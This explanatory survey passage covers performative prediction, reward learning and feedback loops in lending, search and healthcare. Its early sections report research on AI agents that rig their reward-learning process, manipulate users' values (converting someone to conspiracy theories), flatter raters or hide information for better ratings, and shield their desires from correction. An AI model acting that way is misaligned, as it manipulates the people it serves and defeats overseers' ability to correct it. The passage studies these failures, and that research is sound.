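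An agent with a riggable process may follow a plan that is certain to do worse than another plan by every reward function it might learn, which an agent with an unriggable process never does. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by one unit, whichever career results. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" asks her, because doing so earns 9 units and asking the father earns 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's standard (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has this flaw under some relabelling of its reward functions.

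An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

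Only an uninfluenceable process rules out such manipulation. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, though it may need strange goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

They also simulated the child as an agent on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 units, and treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking. It stayed officially undecided between the careers and went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 units. Measured by the correct goal, it earned −0.1, while an agent that used the mother's known answer without asking earned 0.9.

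Their remedy is to ask about a situation that the agent cannot affect. If people tell an agent to pursue whatever goal they write down in an hour, it can write the note itself. If they tell it to pursue the goal they would have written if they had never switched it on, a forged note gives it no information about that goal. The baseline of natural preferences for recommenders relies on a similar idea. However, a process that lets people change the goal while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so the designers would have to get much of the process right in advance, including what counts as "asking" someone.

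### Whose values should count

Even an accurate record of what people want describes only one moment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) considers what an AI should do if its actions can change how people judge those actions. In the paper's framework, a person's state of mind determines the reward from each action, and the action can change that state of mind, so there may be no plan that is best by all the values the person could come to have.

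In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onward, so its best plan over any period long enough for three exposures is to convert him. Recommenders that maximise total engagement over time also judge outcomes roughly by the user's current values.

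Judging everything by Bob's initial values would protect him here, but not if he starts out as a believer. The AI would then keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest by chance, it would try to revive it. Asking him again from time to time what he wants may not help, because if the AI has maintained his beliefs, he will say he wants more. His answers then confirm the model, as the data do at a performatively stable point.

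Initial values can also lead an AI to change the person it is trying to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps pushing him because it counts only his original ambition.

Judging by final values allows for people becoming wiser. But it gives an AI even more freedom to manipulate, because Bob's earlier objections no longer count and converting him raises the AI's reward from the first step. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training assistants on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after reading it. An assistant can then get higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

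They compare five other standards, each with its own difficulty.

| What the AI should maximise | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Reward by the values people would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve beyond those values, and can still influence them badly |
| Reward by current values, using only plans that leave values as they would have been without the AI | Often the only permitted plan is to do nothing |
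| Immediate reward only | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Reward by one set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person's values |
| Improvements over doing nothing by every set of values the person could have | Often no action qualifies |

Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not solve the problem either. An AI that plans only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because the first exposure scores −100, but it will choose clickbait that later loses a user's trust. An AI that plans further ahead has reason to drop the clickbait, but also to convert Bob.

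More fundamentally, the scores do not determine which influence is legitimate. Suppose Bob is a child who hates music lessons at first and later loves them. The scores could be exactly the same, yet many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues found objections to all eight standards, even though they assumed that the AI knows everyone's values and how they change. Their deliberately simple examples show that none of the eight works everywhere, but not that each fails in every practical setting. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

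### Brain-like AI that keeps learning

Many methods for testing and aligning AI systems assume a single fixed model, as the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses a system that would thoroughly break this assumption, a "brain-like" artificial general intelligence that nobody has yet built. It would learn throughout its life by two separate processes. One updates its beliefs about the world, as when a person hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires from a built-in reward function, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

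Byrnes thinks continued updating would bring an AI's desires closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval were part of the reward, the AI might learn to force people to approve. Stopping the updates early would limit this problem, but the AI would keep whatever desires it had at that point. Those could depend on the order of its experiences or on random settings at the start of training.

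The AI might also stop the updates itself. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to start craving them, a strategy he calls deliberate incomplete exploration. An AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change its desires, or edit its own learning rate. This would help if its desires were good, but it would prevent correction if they were bad. Byrnes expects an AI to protect its desires by default, just as a person devoted to preventing nuclear war would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. He does not think this is inevitable, because people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older.

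Selectively stopping updates can also preserve valuable traits, such as concern for a friend. On Byrnes's account, the part of the brain that recognises other people's feelings learns mainly when those people are present. As a result, someone who harms an absent friend and gets away with it does not gradually learn that the friend's suffering is unimportant.

Byrnes considers dependence on early experience a minor danger compared with the difficulty of extending concepts to new situations. An AI that values "human flourishing" would have to apply that idea to technologies and societies unlike any in its training, and might do so in ways people would find plainly wrong. One commenter replied that language models already make reasonable moral judgements about unfamiliar cases, using what they have absorbed from human culture. Byrnes agreed that today's models are basically fine at this, but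 he attributed it mainly to their imitation of human text. He expects later systems to rely less on imitation and more on reinforcement learning.

Another commenter argued that early experience matters much more than Byrnes allows. Animals learn to associate almost any signal with reward, so an AI's desires would depend heavily on its surroundings, and people might have to raise it like a child. Byrnes replied that continued learning usually undoes accidental associations. A mouse that associates a smell with cheese soon loses the association if the cheese stops coming. He also cited identical twins, whose personalities are about as similar when they grow up in different families in the same country as when they grow up together. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he accepts childhood phobias and regional accents as exceptions.

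The evidence from twins is weaker for an AI than for people. Families in one country offer a fairly narrow range of experiences, and twins with similar inborn preferences may seek out similar ones. An AI could have far more control over its experiences and its own learning.

The mouse's association fades because the mouse keeps following the smell and finding no cheese. Continued learning does much less to correct an aversion, because the learner stays away from what it dislikes, just as it stays away from the risky option it abandoned. Byrnes's example of avoiding cigarettes works for this reason.

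## Measuring a loop and weakening it

A bank's records show how each borrower behaved at the interest rate the model led to, but not how the same borrower would have behaved at another rate.

In the borrower example, retraining settled at θ = 0.25, where the bank predicts that 75 per cent of the risky group will default, and 75 per cent do. Very different loops could have produced the same records.

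| Difference without feedback (μ) | Loop gain (ε) | Risky group's default rate in the records | Rate if the bank predicted 50% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 75% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 75% | 55% |

The model detected an existing risk in the top row but created most of the difference between the groups in the bottom row. More records from the same model would not help distinguish these cases, but records from an earlier model might, unless conditions changed in the meantime for another reason, such as a recession.

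### Separating a prediction from its reasons

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, trace the problem to the fact that most models are deterministic. Everyone with the same features x gets the same prediction ŷ, so nobody can compare similar people who received different predictions. The quantity of interest is

M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for people with features x if the model were made to predict ŷ

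To estimate a prediction's effect on the outcome, the researchers fit a second model that predicts the outcome from both x and ŷ. This requires the organisation to have stored its predictions, which few public datasets include. Even then, the estimate is reliable only if the prediction's effect can be distinguished from that of the features. The researchers identify three conditions under which this is possible.

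One way to measure a loop is to randomize the predictions. If the model adds noise to its scores, similar people receive different ones, and the difference in their outcomes shows the effect of the scores. The data support conclusions only about predictions that the model that produced them had some chance of making. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation currently prevents anyone from observing random interest rates, but a Mexican bank did randomly assign rates to existing cardholders in a trial.

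Another is a deployed model that is more complex than the direct link between features and outcomes. Suppose default risk rises in a straight line with debt, apart from any effect of the prediction, while the bank's model contains a curve:

ŷ = 0.5x + 0.1x²

If actual outcomes follow 0.4x + 0.03x² and the direct effect of debt is linear, the x² term can only have come from the prediction. The effect of the prediction is therefore 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 per unit, and the direct effect of debt is 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both estimates depend heavily on the assumption of linearity. If risk itself curves with debt, the method would wrongly attribute that curve to the prediction.

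Some predictions take only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Students just above and just below the cutoff between two labels are nearly identical, so a jump in their outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the label. Applying the result to students far from the cutoff also requires assuming that the label has the same effect on everyone.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census data with simulated responses. With 200,000 cases, a small amount of noise in the predictions was enough for the method to work. When none of the conditions held, the new model did worse with the old model's predictions as an input than without them. Its errors also grew as its predictions moved further from the old model's, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually. Their method assumes that predictions affect only outcomes and not features, so it doesn't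 cover applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score.

### How far a search engine can steer

Random variation can also come from outside the company. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged search results before users saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. They collected 56,971 clicks from 85 volunteers, almost all on Google.

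Moving the top result down one place cut the share of searches in which people clicked on it from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. The effect was largest in searches where Google displayed a shopping box. In those searches, the top result got 66 per cent fewer clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with adverts and boxes than when it was first on a page without them. This estimate is less certain because only 3.2 per cent of the recorded events were of this kind.

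Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. A search engine that ranked results by raw clicks would therefore tend to keep its top result on top, and its data would seem to support that ranking. But Google's own top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did there, so comparing clicks on results in the same position still gives some information about their quality.

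The experiment was designed to measure performative power, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = the maximum, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average distance between z and z_f

Here z is a person's data under the current algorithm and z_f is that person's data under f. Because P is a maximum, measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a shopping site that gets 80 per cent of its search traffic from Google, with 70 per cent of that traffic arriving while the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the results removes 53 per cent of those clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's search traffic.

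The volunteers were people the researchers had contacted personally, though the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain. The changes were also too small for most users to notice. If a search engine put worse results first for months, people might trust its ranking less, which would reduce the engine's power. Clicks are also only half of the loop, whose gain depends on how strongly the next ranking responds to them.

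### Accurate predictions with little effect

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023. If it had worked as intended, its predictions would have been self-negating, because schools would have helped the pupils it flagged. Perdomo and others evaluated it in 2023, partly by predicting from predictions. They found the scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

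*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state neither told schools how to act on the scores nor systematically recorded what they did. The schools may have offered little help, or the help may not have worked. In either case the loop was weak. This is good for the accuracy of later models, but it also means the scores did little to prevent dropout, which was the system's purpose.

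### Holding some people out

In medicine, a hospital can withhold the score from a random group of patients and train the next model on them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large this group should be. If n of N patients are held out, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on n held-out patients. A larger group means a better score for everyone else, but more patients who go without one. If k₂(n) has the form c + a/n, the best size is

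n = √(aN/(k₁ − c))

A population four times as large therefore needs a holdout group only twice as large.

Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a score updated every five years in a population with 400,000 pregnancies in that time, they estimate that the best group size is 10,271, or 2.6 per cent. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same number of expected cases (8,164 against 8,172), so the exact size matters little. They advise choosing a larger group when in doubt, because the number of cases can rise steeply if the group is too small. The figures are illustrative, since the researchers had to use synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more patients.

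Giving some patients worse care on purpose is hard to defend, especially when the condition is serious. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives harm more people. Retraining the score on treated patients makes it underestimate risk for everyone, and never updating it lets it slowly go out of date. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the excess harm from either policy, compared with a perfect score, grows at least in proportion to the population size N. With a holdout group, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). They accept that this argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score.

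The hospital cannot use patients who received a score but no treatment as a comparison group, because doctors chose whom to treat. Doctors may also learn from the scores and apply those lessons to the holdout group. Assigning different doctors to each group would prevent this.

### Estimating the loop gain

A holdout group shows what happens without the model. The loop gain describes the effect of a small change in the model, so measuring it takes two models. A bank could divide its applicants at random into halves A and B, use a slightly different model in each, wait for the outcomes, and retrain separately on each half. The estimate is

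loop gain ≈ (new model A − new model B)/(old model A − old model B)

In the borrower example with μ = ε = 0.2, suppose the bank deploys θ = 0.2 for one half of its borrowers and θ = 0.3 for the other. With unlimited data, the retrained models are 0.24 and 0.26. The gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.02, so the gain is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. A recession that raised defaults equally in both halves would not change the gap between the retrained models.

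With n borrowers in each half, chance alone makes the two new models differ. The standard error of the estimate is about

√(2v/n)/(gap between the old models)

where v is the variance that one borrower contributes, about 0.19 here. The table shows how many borrowers the bank needs for a standard error of 0.05, which would let it report a gain of 0.2 as roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

| Difference between the two predictions | Borrowers needed in each half |
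|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 15,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 60,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 375,000 |

A test with a wide gap needs fewer borrowers but may miss changes in the gain within that gap. In the bank failure example, comparing the two outer stable points would give a gain of 1, although the gain is 0.6 near each of them and 1.2 at the midpoint.

Memory causes a different error. In the lending example where half of any rise in defaults persists into the next round, the full gain was 0.67, but the bank can measure only the direct response of 0.17 in the first round because both halves of the test start with the same history. If the bank keeps the halves separate and deploys each retrained model in its own half, it can measure the full 0.67 in the second round. By then, the gap between the models is only a sixth of its original size, so the estimate is much noisier.

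The test also assumes that neither half affects the other. If a share s of each half's response depends on the other half's model, the test measures the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2s, which is half the gain at s = 0.25 and zero at s = 0.5. A navigation app would have this problem if it showed different forecasts to two halves of the drivers on one road. Both halves would meet the same traffic, so the test would detect no loop. Competition between the halves makes the test overestimate the response, as when a job centre trains more people in one half and they take jobs from people in the other. Assigning whole towns to each model reduces spillover, but outcomes within a town tend to be correlated, so the bank would need more borrowers for the same precision.

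A model with many parameters has no single gain, because people may respond strongly to one change to the model and hardly at all to another. Comparing two models measures the gain in only one direction of change.

Sampling errors also carry over from one retraining to the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops confidence regions for repeated retraining, which require an estimate of how strongly the deployed model affects the data. The linear rule shows why. If each retraining adds an independent error with variance σ², the model's variance eventually settles at σ²/(1 − b²). The typical error is then 15 per cent larger than after a single retraining at a gain of 0.5, and 2.3 times as large at a gain of 0.9. A bank that calculated its margin of error from the latest dataset alone would make it too small.

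### Searching for the optimum

Once the bank has measured its loop, it can look for the performative optimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe several approaches, which differ mainly in what the bank has to know beforehand.

The most efficient approach is for the bank to assume a form for the distribution map, estimate the map from its data, and then calculate the best model. In the borrower example, the two deployments that measured the gain are enough to estimate μ = ε = 0.2, so the optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε), is 0.33. But the result is sensitive to errors in ε. If the bank estimated ε as 0.1 or 0.3 and its model still fitted the data at the stable point, it would calculate an optimum of 0.28 or 0.44. If the assumed form is wrong, more data will not remove the resulting error.

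Performative gradient methods can work without assuming a functional form for how the data respond to the model. A bank, for example, deploys slightly different models, sees which has the lower performative risk, and adjusts its model in that direction. This takes many deployments, and it can end at a poor model unless the performative risk is convex.

Bandit methods explore more widely. After deploying θ, the bank can calculate the loss any other model θ′ would have had on the same data. The performative risk of θ′ differs from that loss by at most Lε‖θ′ − θ‖, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the borrower example, the bank can use this bound at the stable point to rule out every model below 0.05 or above 0.45 without deploying any. The bank needs a reliable upper bound on ε, and the search is very slow when there are many parameters. With ten parameters, halving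 the error takes about 2,000 times as much data, while the two-stage method takes four times as much if its assumed form is right.

All of these methods can lead to more steering. In the borrower example, the slope of the performative risk is

2(θ − μ − εθ) − 2εθ

The first term is the slope with the data held fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the data. At the stable point the first term is zero and the second is −0.1, so if a bank raises θ from there to lower its risk, the initial reduction comes entirely from steering the data. Performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering.

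Optimisation can also place burdens on people that the loss does not measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when applicants change their features to get a better decision, a firm's optimal rule burdens them more if the firm assumes they are all perfectly rational than under a broad range of other assumptions. But the knowledge gained from these experiments can serve other goals. A bank that knows how default varies with its predictions could choose the model that leads to the fewest defaults, even if that model makes default harder to predict.

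### Reducing the gain

Not every loop needs weakening. A hospital, for example, wants its readmission score to help prevent readmissions. Fybish and Susnjak describe a disagreement between people who would use such effects for good and people who would counteract them. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds neither position satisfactory, because using the effects may let values undermine a model's credibility, while counteracting them may sacrifice real benefits.

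Remedies for a loop that needs weakening differ in what they correct. The table applies three of them to loops with gains of 0.9 and −1.5. The fourth column shows how far a permanent one-point error in the records shifts the resting point when the original gain is 0.9.

| Measure | Gain of 0.9 becomes | Gain of −1.5 becomes | Shift from a one-point error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | −1.5 | 10 points | |
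| Move only halfway to each new fit | 0.95 | −0.25 | 10 points | Slower correction of errors |
| Penalty that halves the fitted value | 0.45 | −0.75 | 0.9 points | Biased predictions |
| Half anchor data | 0.45 | −0.75 | 0.9 points | Collecting the data |

Smaller steps stop the swings in the second loop but don't change the resting point, so they don't reduce the magnified error in the first. A penalty for moving away from the previous model has the same limitation, because it also makes the steps smaller.

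A penalty that pulls the model towards a fixed value reduces the magnification, but it also pulls correct predictions towards that value. Anchor data avoid this bias if they describe the right population under the right conditions. Holdout groups and randomly approved loans can supply such data, but patients in the holdout group go without a score, and the lender bears the extra defaults. Anchor data that contain the same error as the other records lower the gain but still leave a shift of 1.8 points.

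Retraining less often slows a loop without changing its gain per round. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, collecting more cases between deployments reduces the number of deployments needed but raises the total number of cases. Waiting to collect more cases works best when people respond strongly to the model's predictions, while frequent small updates work better when the response is weak.

An organisation can also weaken a loop by acting less strongly on its predictions. If a bank adds one point of interest for each point of predicted default instead of two, it halves the gain of the interest-rate loop, but the interest it charges then covers less of the risk.

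### Testing before release

Testing a new model on a few users and withdrawing it if something goes wrong leaves the gain unchanged, but it can stop a bad update from affecting the next one. The test needs an evaluation that does not share the training signal's flaws, and the organisation has to keep the old model ready. Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already changed. On X, people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm even after it was switched off. If half of any effect persists from one round to the next, an eighth remains after three rounds.

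A small test can also mislead if its users react differently from everyone else, as with the agency that tests its model only in Bavaria. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong such a test can be. They assume little about how people respond, except that small changes in the model or the data have small effects.

In a simplified version, the largest possible error depends on the share of people whose data the predictions change. Suppose the loss on each person lies between 0 and 1, and this share is at most r. The responses can lower the average loss by at most r in the test and raise it by at most r in the population. The two results can therefore differ by up to 2r, in addition to ordinary sampling error. That is 10 percentage points if 5 per cent of people respond, and 60 if 30 per cent do.

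A navigation company can estimate this share by counting the drivers in its test who changed their route. Rodemann and colleagues applied their own limits to German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and found the same trade-off. The more people a job centre sends to training because of its predictions, the weaker the guarantee that what it learns from them will hold for the whole population. They also show that retraining on data the model has already influenced can sometimes tighten the guarantee.
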